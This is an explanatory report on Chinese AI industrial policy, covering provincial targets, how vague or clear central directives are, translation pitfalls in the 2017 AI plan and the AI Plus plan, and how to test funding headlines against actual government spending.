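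These figures probably reflect more than competition for promotion. The boundary of "core" AI is loose, so provinces may have counted different things. Every province can aim for 6 per cent growth without the plans conflicting, but if the provinces' yuan targets for the AI industry sum to three times the national one, either the national target is too low or many local ones are too high. Officials' records on growth are also visible every year, but Chinese leaders have not published how much a local AI industry counts towards promotion.

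Nesta found that Sichuan's target for its core AI industry was double Beijing city's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Khanal and colleagues instead give Sichuan a lower 2020 target than Beijing, 50 billion yuan against 112 billion, but they estimated the Beijing figure. Comparing Sichuan with Guangdong avoids this problem. Both provinces aimed for 50 billion yuan in 2020, although Khanal and colleagues rank Guangdong second for the strength of its AI companies and Sichuan ninth.

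### Vague and clear directives

The central government could have prevented much of this by giving each province a quota. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues that Chinese leaders choose when to be vague. In her terms, they issue grey directives when they want local officials to experiment, black directives to endorse something clearly and spread it, and red directives to forbid something or set a strict limit.

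Policy on rural industry, for example, moved from grey to black. In 1979 the State Council neither approved nor banned enterprises run by rural collectives, and told local governments to explore what suited their conditions. It endorsed these businesses in 1984, after they had succeeded, and their number rose sharply nationwide. For water, by contrast, the State Council set a red line in 2011. It capped national use at 670 billion cubic metres a year, divided the total into quotas and made meeting them part of officials' evaluations.

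Ang sorted 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 with a computer program that counted words associated with each type. About 23 per cent were grey, 20 per cent black and 14 per cent red, while the rest were mostly routine notices. Clear directives (black and red) were more common than vague (grey) ones, contrary to the usual picture of Chinese policy. New industries, which include AI and e-commerce, had the highest share of grey directives at 59 per cent. The percentages are approximate because the program gave each document one label, even if some passages were strict and others loose.

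Ang counts wording as grey when it is vague about scope or goals. The tasks in the 2017 AI plan look grey by this standard, since few of them have a number or a date. Such wording can mean that the leaders wanted many local attempts before deciding which to support, though a foreign reader may take it as a sign that they were not serious. A document's rank alone doesn't settle whether it is vague. Among State Council and Party "opinions", the category that AI Plus belongs to, 37 per cent were grey and 30 per cent black.

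### Reining in the response

A vague directive can create a problem for the central government if too many officials make the same choice. Data centres are a recent example. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan that local governments raced to build them to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators, often paying little attention to whether the local grid could supply the power or whether anyone needed the computing.

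The result was small, scattered facilities that compete for a limited supply of advanced chips and use them less efficiently than the large cloud companies do. A county that built a data centre could report success even if much of the equipment stood idle, because the target was for construction rather than use.

Xi criticised this sort of duplication at a conference on urban policy in July 2025. He said new local projects were "always the same few things", named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked the remarks to worries about falling prices at home and trade disputes abroad. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) added that crowding into the same sectors was feeding overcapacity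 and delaying consolidation. The occasion gave the criticism weight, as it was the first such conference in ten years according to Qiushi (2026), the Party's main theoretical journal. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, reported the remarks on its front page.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed the following March, called for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. Schaefer reads the phrase as the central government taking back authority over where data centres go. The plan also called for further work on a national network that would send computing work to underused centres, which could rescue some of the facilities that local officials built too eagerly. In Ang's terms, though, "orderly" is still a grey word. The plan attaches no equivalent of the water quotas to it, so a mayor who wants a data centre can argue that this one is orderly.

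### A weaker response to AI Plus?

Six weeks after Xi's remarks, the State Council published AI Plus and asked every province to spread AI through its economy. A province can adopt AI without trying to build its own AI industry, so the two messages are compatible, but an official could easily think they conflict. The lead agency had also changed since 2017. According to Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the National Development and Reform Commission wrote AI Plus and soon issued a follow-up for energy with the national energy regulator.

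Sheehan now describes such plans as "call and response", in which leaders announce a priority and officials, companies and investors react in the hope of promotion or profit. This is close to his wish list idea but gives private investors a larger part. He thinks the best Chinese start-ups usually avoided government subsidies and the paperwork that came with them, and that policies worked mainly by persuading investors and entrepreneurs to rush into a field.

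In September 2025, Sheehan doubted that AI Plus would work as well as its predecessors. Local governments had less to spend because income from land sales had fallen, and government revenue had dropped from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about 25 billion dollars in 2021 to 8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government after several years of erratic regulation. AI was also harder to adopt than the phone apps that had brought small businesses online after 2015. A restaurant could start taking orders through an app fairly easily, while a factory may have to reorganise its work around an AI system.

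He also set out the opposite case. Richer places such as Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangdong still had money and could show others what worked. China's factories and hardware makers gave it unusually good conditions for testing AI in industry. Some useful measures cost little, such as opening up publicly funded data or encouraging courts to let companies train AI on copyrighted work. The plan also gave officials political cover to experiment, which matters because a failed project can damage a career.

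Sheehan leaned towards the pessimistic case, partly because he thinks such documents have most of their effect in roughly the first two years. For AI Plus, that period ends in 2027, the deadline for its 70 per cent target. If AI did spread quickly through China over the next decade, he expected the cause to be an economic recovery, cheaper technology or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs, rather than this policy.

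Evidence from early 2026 is mixed. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written by Arcesati for the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that local governments were joining the AI Plus campaign despite being short of money, while many Chinese AI companies struggled to make a profit. If joining only means publishing a plan, it is weak evidence of how much those governments would spend. Private finance looked healthier than Sheehan had feared. Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that AI developers including Zhipu and MiniMax had recently listed on stock exchanges, and that some large banks were aiming for about 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative firms. That money reaches companies without going through city budgets, so it could support AI even where local officials have little to offer.

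## What does translation change?

Provincial officials respond to a plan's Chinese text, while most foreign readers work from an English version. Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", its nouns rarely show whether they are singular or plural, and its verbs have no tense. An English translator has to supply all of these, which may make a goal sound firmer or grander.

### "The primary centre" or "a major centre"?

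The best-known goal in China's AI plan, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is for 2030. The Chinese wording is 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, word for word "become world main AI innovation centre". DigiChina's translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". The analysis that Creemers and colleagues published alongside that translation uses the same phrase in one place and "premier innovation center" in another. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) chose "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" in its rival translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The Chinese government published its own English summary on the day it released the plan. That summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the goal as "becoming a global innovation center in this field".

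China could be a major centre with the United States still ahead of it, but to be the primary centre it would have to overtake every other country.

The word 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "main" or "major", and the plan uses it in both senses. The phrase 世界主要发达国家 starts with the same four characters as the name of the 2030 centre, and DigiChina and FLIA both translated it as "the world's major developed countries". But in the goals for 2025, AI becomes the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which both translated as "the main driving force".

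The surrounding text supports "a major centre". The State Council wanted AI to help China join the front ranks of innovative countries (跻身创新型国家前列), which implies that other countries will be there too. It also wanted "a batch" (一批) of world-leading bases for research and training. The drafters could rank something first plainly, as they did in another passage where data and knowledge become the "first factor" (第一要素) of economic growth. The official English summary also fits "a major centre", but it deserves less weight because officials writing for foreigners had reason to sound modest. However, the 2030 goals also have China occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which supports "the main centre". That translation is possible, but it is a weak basis for claiming that China had set a date for overtaking everyone else.

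Both full translations, DigiChina's and FLIA's, also omit a qualifier. In the Chinese text, China's AI is to reach a world-leading level 总体 ("overall") by 2030, which leaves room for weak spots. A one-paragraph summary on a legal website, China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, kept the qualifier as "will generally be world-leading".

### Safety, security and "robot alienation"

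The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital-currency proposal, discussed the translation in a 2017 comment on the forum LessWrong, under a link to the analysis by Creemers and colleagues. Dai retranslated the plan's section on supervising AI, objecting that the translators had used "security" throughout, whatever the context.

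安全 occurs eight times there, counting the heading. DigiChina translates it as "security" or "secure" every time. Dai kept "security" once for national security and twice for cybersecurity, but changed four others to "safety" or "safe" and one to "safety and security". The heading changed from an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" to an "AI safety" one. FLIA's translators made nearly the same split. DigiChina's translators were also inconsistent. They translated 安全监管 as "security supervision" in this heading but as "safety supervision" in the plan's passage on law and ethics.

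Most of the section supports Dai. The State Council wanted tests of AI systems' complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, and attention to jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. None of that is about attackers. But the section starts with national security and the protection of secrets, so using "safety" throughout would also be wrong. An English reader may also take "AI safety" to mean research on keeping powerful systems under human control, which is narrower than what the State Council described.

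By 2025, translators were explaining their choice between "safety" and "security" to readers. In CSET's English version of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a translator's note defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. The translator chose between them case by case, according to the note. Readers can use these definitions to question a choice. For example, item 14 is titled "Boost security capability levels", but the risks it lists include opaque models, algorithmic bias and hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), which are mostly accidental by the translator's definition.

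A stranger phrase in the 2017 plan is 机器人异化, which DigiChina translated as "robot alienation" and the State Council named as a problem for countries to study together. Dai explained that 异化 combines the characters for "different" and "transform" and usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation. A web search found few uses of the whole phrase outside the plan, and Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots developing values alien to ours. Another commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

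Dai's reading is still a guess, but it fits the context better, because the drafters paired the phrase with safety supervision and dealt with job losses separately, in a passage on retraining. FLIA's translation also uses "robot alienation", but its sentence matches DigiChina's almost word for word, so FLIA may not have chosen the term independently.

### From "strive" to "will"

Chinese planners have a range of verbs for different degrees of commitment. An English summary can easily turn them all into "will".

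| Chinese | Usual English | What would satisfy it | What "will" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 力争 (*lizheng*) | strive to | A serious attempt | A promise of the result |
| 基本实现 (*jiben shixian*) | basically achieve | Most of the result, with gaps | Completion |
| 推动 (*tuidong*) | promote, push for | Support for work that others may do | Responsibility for getting it done |
| 探索 (*tansuo*) | explore | A study or a trial | A decision to go ahead |

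In the 2017 plan, 力争 ("strive to") appears in the basic principles, in a passage on disruptive breakthroughs, but not in the dated goals, which use plain verbs such as 达到 ("reach") and 成为 ("become"). Using "will" in those goals doesn't strengthen a weaker Chinese verb, but the translator still has to choose a tone. FLIA's translators often wrote "we shall", which would create a duty in an English contract. DigiChina's wrote "will" for the 2020 and 2025 goals but "should" for the opening line of the 2030 goals. A careful English reader might conclude that the State Council was less sure of the last step, although the Chinese wording has no such change.

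English versions of AI Plus vary in the same way. In CSET's version, the penetration rate "will exceed 70%" by 2027. In China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government republished on its English website, the rate is "expected to surpass 70 percent". "Will" sounds like a binding target and "expected" like an anticipatory one, but the Chinese has only the verb 超, "exceed", which doesn't show which kind it is.

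China Daily also dropped 基本 ("basically") from the 2035 goal, so in its translation AI would support "realizing" socialist modernisation. The Party's timetable is to basically achieve modernisation by 2035 and to become a great modern socialist country by the middle of the century. Without the adverb, an English reader would expect the finished result about 15 years early.

Local officials use 基本 ("basically") to give themselves leeway in meeting targets. Under the Chongqing municipal government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the framework for regulating AI is to be 基本健全, "basically sound", by 2030. The same sentence sets a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy". Officials could claim to have met the first target with some rules still missing, but they would miss the second if those industries reached only 240 billion yuan.

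In 2017 the State Council used the verb 推动 ("promote") for the creation of international AI organisations. If a translator had written "will establish", a reader checking in 2024 might have recorded a broken promise. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. The proposal alone would count as "promoting" such a body.

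The weakest of the four verbs, 探索 ("explore"), can be ambiguous when another verb follows it. In AI Plus's line on health assistants for everyone, it comes directly before 推广 ("spread"), with no conjunction. CSET translates this as "Explore the promotion of" the assistants. *China releases AI Plus policy*, in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, has "Explore and roll out". A hospital manager would expect trials from CSET's version and the product itself from the newsletter's. 探索 also governs the phrase about general AI (通用人工智能) in the 15th Five-Year Plan.

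### Seventy per cent of what?

Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption*, an English summary of AI Plus, gives the 2027 target as 70 per cent of the population using AI, or nearly one billion people. The Chinese, from the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%, literally "new-generation smart devices, AI agents and so on, application penetration rate over 70%". The Chinese wording does not mention the population.

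In Chinese, the 2030 target has the same wording as the 2027 target, with 90 in place of 70. CSET's translator used "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so an English reader might wrongly think the measure had changed. Geopolitechs translates the same Chinese term as "usage rate", "penetration" and "adoption rate", and also explains the target as 70 per cent of people. The newsletter Sinocism printed Chinese and English together in its version of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2025), and used "penetration rate" for both years.

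Readers also disagree about 应用, which can mean either "applications" or the act of applying. Sinocism treats devices and agents as examples of applications, while Sheehan lists applications as a third item beside them. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, takes the target to be 70 per cent adoption of AI applications in the policy's six priority areas. That reading would include laboratories, factories and government offices as well as consumers.

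Chinese officials have defined such measures elsewhere. An official list of 5G targets, *关键任务指标* ("Key Task Indicators"), sets a 普及率 of 85 per cent for individual users, defined as 5G phone users divided by the national population. It also sets a 渗透率 of 45 per cent for industry, defined as the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in their operations. An English translator could call either one "penetration". The 5G list gives some support to reading the AI Plus target as a share of the population, because it uses 普及率 for a share of people. But its drafters included "individual users" in the measure's name, and the State Council did not do so in AI Plus.

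Whether China meets the target could depend on the missing definition. China Innovation Watch, drawing on CNNIC's official internet survey, *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), reports that 602 million people used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. That was 42.8 per cent of the population and 353 million more people than a year earlier. Reaching 70 per cent by the end of 2027 would take about 380 million more users in two years, little more than the increase in 2025 alone. But AI Plus refers to devices and agents, and its list of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and wearables. The figure could be very different from the survey's if owning an AI phone is enough, and much lower if a person or firm must also use an agent.

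Local governments have copied the phrase anyway. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims for 70 per cent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent in 2027, 10 points above it. The plan omits 应用 from the first figure and includes it in the second, apparently without meaning a different measure. In November 2026, Yicai's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026) reported that Jilin province had adopted the 90 per cent target in the State Council's wording.

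### How to check a translation

For a reader without Chinese, the easiest check is to compare two translations and look for disagreements. In DigiChina's English, the core AI industry is to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020, "exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries". It sounds as if the core industry would reach both figures. FLIA has the core industry driving related industries past 1 trillion, which is what the Chinese means. (Both figures measure the size of industries, not government spending.)

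FLIA's version is worse elsewhere. DigiChina translates one line as "Establish an AI Plan Implementation Office", while FLIA has "Establish AI planning and promote it to offices", so a reader of FLIA's version would miss one of the plan's few real assignments of authority.

Sometimes both translations are wrong. The State Council wanted officials to work out who or what would be the legal subject (法律主体) in cases involving AI, meaning the person or body that can hold rights and duties under the law. DigiChina translates this task as clarifying "the main body of AI", and FLIA translates it as clarifying "the legalities of AI". Neither version conveys the question officials were meant to answer.

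Translators' notes are useful where a literal translation would mislead. The 2017 plan mentions a research programme called 核高基, an abbreviation made from the first characters of "core", "high-end" and "basic". DigiChina transliterated the name as "Hegaoji" and explained in a footnote that it covers core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software. FLIA translated it as "nuclear high base", because 核 can also mean "nuclear". FLIA listed the three technologies in brackets, but anyone who quoted the name alone could make it sound like a nuclear project.

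Tracing a phrase through earlier documents shows what officials have meant by it, as the 5G list does for 普及率. Searching for the Chinese characters works best, because the English changes from one translator to the next. In *读懂北京:“人工智能+”行动计划* (2025), the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office explains that it settles authoritative English versions of the city's policy terms with a local university and a translators' association, to help foreigners understand Beijing's policies. Such a version is good evidence of how a government wants foreigners to read a term, which may differ from how its own officials read it.

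Machine translation lets anyone consult the original, but its fluent English doesn't show when 安全 had two possible meanings or when the software added the word "the". A confident guess does the most harm with abbreviations, slogans and rare phrases such as 机器人异化. A reader can ask a chatbot for every plausible reading of a phrase, and for any English words that have no counterpart in the Chinese, then check the answer against the characters and a published translation. The Japanese agency NEDO opens its provisional translation of the State Council's *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017) with a warning to consult the Chinese original before quoting the plan or relying on it for an important decision.

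## How can a reader tell whether money stands behind a target?

The State Council's goal of a 1-trillion-yuan core AI industry by 2030 is a target for the industry's size, which companies could reach with no public money. English-language commentary has often described it as a Chinese plan to invest 150 billion dollars in AI, a mistake readers can make even with an accurate translation. If an AI firm receives a grant of 2 million yuan and sells software worth 100 million, the industry total grows by 100 million, but the government has spent only 2 million.

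### Five questions to ask of a sum

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It treats a Chinese sum as comparable with US federal spending on AI research only if the money came from the central government, was mainly for AI, was for research and development, and was likely to materialise.

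The last test uses four labels for money. "Actual" money is already spent. "Estimated" money is for work under way and is expected to be spent by the end of the year. "Budgeted" money is in an official budget for an established programme. "Aspirational" money is anything else, such as a sum for a programme that does not exist yet or a ceiling on what a programme might spend over its whole life.

A reader can turn these tests into five questions that reduce a headline to a yearly public outlay:

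1. Is the sum spending or the size of an industry? If it is the size of an industry, there is no outlay to calculate.
2. How many years does it cover? Divide by that number.
3. Who pays? Keep only the government's share.
4. How much has the government paid, and how much has it only pledged?
5. What does the money buy? Research grants, data centres and company shares are hard to compare with one another.

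Moderate exaggerations in a funding figure multiply, so together they produce a very large one. If a fund runs for ten years, the government supplies a quarter of it and half the money arrives, the government spends an average of one eightieth of the headline figure each year.

### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

In May 2018 the port city of Tianjin, near Beijing, announced 100 billion yuan in funds for AI, then about 15.7 billion dollars. Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a news report on a company's website, contrasted the sum in its headline with an EU plan to spend 1.78 billion dollars. American commentators compared the sum with US federal research spending. The table shows the five questions applied to the announcement.

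| Question | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or industry size? | An investment fund, so spending | 100 billion yuan |
| How many years? | Ten | 10 billion yuan a year |
| Who pays? | Government supplies 20 to 30 per cent | 2 to 3 billion yuan a year |
| Pledged or paid? | 43 per cent of the target arrives | 0.9 to 1.3 billion yuan a year |
| What does it buy? | Shares in companies | An unknown part of that for research |

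The result is roughly 135 to 200 million dollars a year, or about 1 per cent of the headline figure. Tianjin's accounts are not public, so the assumptions are based on what is normal for funds of this kind. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019, CSET) gives ten years as the usual upper limit for investing such a fund's capital. The government's share comes from *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong 2024). The 43 per cent is the proportion of their combined target that Chinese government funds had raised by early 2020.

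Tianjin may have done better than average. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, cites an investment executive who said that governments in some coastal provinces could provide up to 70 per cent of a fund's target. At that rate Tianjin would have supplied 7 billion yuan (1.1 billion dollars) a year, still only a fourteenth of the headline figure.

It was public from the start that Tianjin planned to raise the money from financial organisations in China and abroad, private companies and other market players. The money was also meant for a broad purpose. China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* describes 30 billion yuan of it as a sub-fund for smart devices and for upgrading traditional industries. Colvin and colleagues concluded that the sum did not appear to be annual, focused on research, provided by the central government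 or an actual outlay, so it failed all their tests except perhaps the one about AI.

A reader needs to know who pays into a fund as well as how many years it covers. Shanghai announced a fund of about the same size four months later, according to CGTN's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018). CSET quotes Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who compared Shanghai's 15 billion dollars over ten years with 2 billion over five at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and warned that a Chinese provincial government might outspend the US federal government. That would be 1.5 billion dollars a year for Shanghai and 400 million for DARPA. But if Shanghai supplied the usual 20 to 30 per cent of its fund, its own share would be 300 to 450 million a year, about the same as DARPA alone.

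### How much did China spend in 2018?

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been 12 billion dollars in 2017 and would reach at least 70 billion by 2020, which implied growth of 80 per cent a year. Jamieson did not publish a method, and did not separate government spending from company spending or research from purchases. Other writers made their own assumptions about what the figure covered. Acharya and Arnold cite a 2019 opinion article in The Hill that compared the 70 billion with the 4 billion dollars the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development.

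Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate the public research money directly. They began with the finance ministry's figures for 2018, which put science and technology spending by all levels of government at 832.7 billion yuan, including about 437 billion for civilian research and development. The ministry did not list AI separately, so they looked at two programmes that published project details, and they assumed that the rest of the budget was similar.

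For basic research, they examined grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A keyword search put AI at 3.1 per cent of the grant money, while the foundation's own categories put it at 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. For applied research, they examined 594 sub-projects in the National Key R&D Programs. They counted 22 as AI under a strict test and 85 under a generous one that also admitted robotics and "smart" systems. They estimated that AI received 3 to 10 per cent of the applied budget. This gave a civilian total of 1.7 to 5.7 billion dollars, nearly all of it for applied research.

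Defence spending was harder to estimate. About 309 billion yuan of the ministry's science spending had no description, and earlier scholars had assumed that at least part of it was military. Acharya and Arnold assumed that at most 60 per cent of it was research and that AI made up 1 to 10 per cent of that research. They estimated civilian and military AI research together at 2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars.

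They attached "very low certainty" to that range and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that the government had spent a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it had not spent tens of billions. The second conclusion is more useful. Spending tens of billions would have meant putting at least a fifth of all civilian research money into AI, and they found no sign of that in the two programmes. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that the lower estimate, if accurate, would weaken part of the case for more American spending.

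Colvin and colleagues estimated a far smaller figure, 138 million dollars for 2018. They counted a project only if AI was its main purpose under the definition used for the US federal budget. In the National Key R&D Programs, 61 projects matched AI-related keywords, but only 11 met the definition, worth 24 million dollars. Grants from the National Natural Science Foundation added 32 million. The other 82 million came from a national AI "megaproject" with a budget of 870 million yuan and 16 research tasks. Ten of the tasks qualified, and they assumed that all 16 would receive equal shares of the budget.

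Colvin and colleagues call their figure of 138 million dollars a lower bound, so it would be a mistake to quote it as China's AI budget. The two programmes they could analyse fully made up only about a tenth of the 60 billion dollars that Chinese governments spent on civilian research that year. They also warn against scaling the result up, because they picked programmes already known to fund AI. The figure isn't truly a yearly sum either, because they assumed the megaproject's budget would cover several years. Salaries are also not comparable, because Chinese foundation grants cannot pay senior researchers, while American ones can cover up to two months of their salary.

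Colvin and colleagues put CSET's range for the same three programmes at 211 to 452 million dollars. The stricter definition of AI therefore lowers the figure by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Most of the remaining gap between 138 million and several billion comes from CSET's assumption that the rest of the research budget resembled the sample. Both results are compatible with public research spending in the low billions, but neither can be compared directly with 70 billion.

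The American figure in such comparisons also needs checking. Colvin and colleagues cite a federal estimate for 2020 of $654 million for projects mainly about AI and $319 million for AI work within other projects. These were planned sums, so they count as budgeted rather than actual spending on the researchers' scale.

### Guidance funds and their targets

The largest Chinese sums usually come from guidance funds like Tianjin's. A government body sets a target, puts in part of the money and looks for partners to supply the rest. Officials call the partners' money "social capital", which sounds private, but much of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks. The fund then buys shares in companies or passes the money to smaller funds that do so. To attract partners, the government often gives up some of its profits and accepts more of the losses.

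A fund can be measured by four totals: its target, the money partners have committed, the money they have paid in, and the money that has reached a company. Announcements usually give the target. CSET counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against a combined target of 11 trillion. Much of the money raised never reached a project.

Wei and colleagues found that only 26 per cent of 1,849 funds had met their targets by 2021, and 34 per cent had made at least one investment. Their commercial database may have missed some investments, but the shortfall is too large to be explained that way. Funds in the western and north-eastern provinces were the least likely to reach their targets. The executive who spoke of 70 per cent on the coast said that governments elsewhere, such as in the north, might supply no more than 10 per cent and leave the fund managers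 to find the rest. Poorer provinces also had fewer promising companies to invest in. New leaders often neglected a predecessor's fund and launched another, so old targets remained on record. This account rests on interviews with only five people in Beijing, but the regional pattern is visible in the data.

Even Shenzhen, a rich city, closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Nesta points out that local governments have a motive to announce more than they can raise, because a large fund signals compliance with Beijing.

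Fundraising may have improved since then. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that 2,023 funds, excluding infrastructure partnerships, had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan against a target of 10.39 trillion at the end of 2024. That is 62 per cent of the target, but committed money has not necessarily been paid in. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, puts commitments at over 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with about half of that invested. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless "commitments" means something closer to targets in the RAND study. Before comparing totals, a reader needs to know whether each one counts money targeted, committed or invested.

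Adding a parent fund's capital to that of its sub-funds also counts the same yuan twice. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of ownership and found that 73 per cent of the money passed through intermediate funds.

Acharya and Arnold's estimate for AI shows how far investment can fall short of a fund's target. They found 48 large funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of 628 billion dollars. By late 2018, the funds had probably raised at most a third of that, about 209 billion. If they had invested a fifth of it that year, which is fast for a guidance fund, they would have invested about 40 billion. Most of the funds also covered other technologies, so AI companies would have received between 2 and 8 billion, an upper estimate based on generous assumptions.

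### The chip fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is the main exception. The Chinese government set it up in 2014 with a target of 120 billion yuan, and it raised 138.7 billion. A second round raised 204 billion in 2019, and a third raised 344 billion in 2024. The three rounds total about 687 billion yuan, or close to 100 billion dollars.

The fund's backers were easy to identify and had money of their own. They included the finance ministry, the state-owned China Development Bank and the state tobacco company. The fund also invested quickly, at about a fifth of its capital a year according to Acharya and Arnold. At that rate, the first round delivered around 28 billion yuan a year, a fifth of its headline figure, while Tianjin delivered perhaps a hundredth of its own.

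The later rounds are stronger evidence of intent than the first. In 2022 investigators accused senior managers of embezzling state money and steering billions of yuan to favoured firms, yet two years later the government went ahead with the largest round so far. By continuing to pay after an expensive scandal, leaders showed that they would bear costs for the goal, which a plan published in advance could not show. The spending does not show whether they got the chips they wanted.

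### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Spending has grown a great deal since 2018, and most recent estimates cover data centres and equipment rather than research. Fintech News Hong Kong reported a Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan (84 to 98 billion dollars) in 2025, with the government supplying as much as 400 billion yuan (about 56 billion dollars). Public AI spending in the tens of billions of dollars is therefore plausible now, although it was not in 2018.

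The government's share is uncertain. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites researchers at Renmin University who expected the large technology companies and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in the same year. Adding this to the bank's estimate of 400 billion yuan in government money gives more than the bank's total. The two estimates probably overlap, perhaps because the state-owned telecoms operators can count as either companies or government.

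For research, the official budget is a better starting point. Chinese governments planned to spend 1.24 trillion yuan on science and technology in 2025. Applying CSET's 2018 estimates of AI's share gives 17 to 58 billion yuan for civilian AI research, about 2.4 to 8 billion dollars. That share has almost certainly risen since ChatGPT appeared, so the true figure is probably higher, but only a new count of projects would show by how much.

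Beraja and colleagues estimate that the government funds invested 912 billion dollars in the decade to mid-2023, 23 per cent of it in AI firms. The AI share is about 21 billion dollars a year, well above CSET's range for 2018. But the category is very broad, covering 1.4 million firms with AI in their official registration. The 912 billion may also include money that had not yet reached a company, since it is close to Wang's figure for committed capital. Governments pay their own share from taxes and land sales, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

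Two newer announcements show why the five questions are still needed. In March 2025 the head of China's planning agency announced a national venture fund that would raise 1 trillion yuan (138 billion dollars) over 20 years, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, and much of it is expected to come from local governments and private firms. The fund that the planning agency and the finance ministry launched later that year was worth 100 billion yuan, or 5 billion a year, and it also invests in quantum technology and medicines. A separate 60-billion-yuan national AI fund dates from January 2025, but Wang notes that part of its money came from the chip fund's 2024 round, so the two funds overlap.

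In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The Standard reported that discussions were at an early stage and details could change. On the same day as Bloomberg's report, Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) described China as "committing" the money.

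The plan implies spending 400 billion yuan a year, and state telecoms companies would run most of the centres. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that China Telecom, one of the two operators named, planned to cut its total capital spending by 9.2 per cent in 2026, to 73 billion yuan, while spending much more of it on AI. The plan's yearly spending is more than five times that budget, so it would need large new loans, money from Beijing or contributions from many other firms. If the government adopts the plan, those would be the signs of funding to look for.

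### Britain, India and the United States

Democracies publish better budgets, but their announcements need the same checks. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised 800 million pounds for a very powerful "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh and 500 million to give researchers computing power for AI. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved both, arguing that the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent 31 million pounds on a building for the machine. In June 2025 Labour revived the project with up to 750 million pounds, this time in a review that set departments' budgets for several years.

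In late 2023, a foreign reader would have seen a named site, a sum and a minister's promise. These all look like commitment, but the money had no line in an approved budget. The 2025 version had that backing, although "up to" means the figure is still a maximum.

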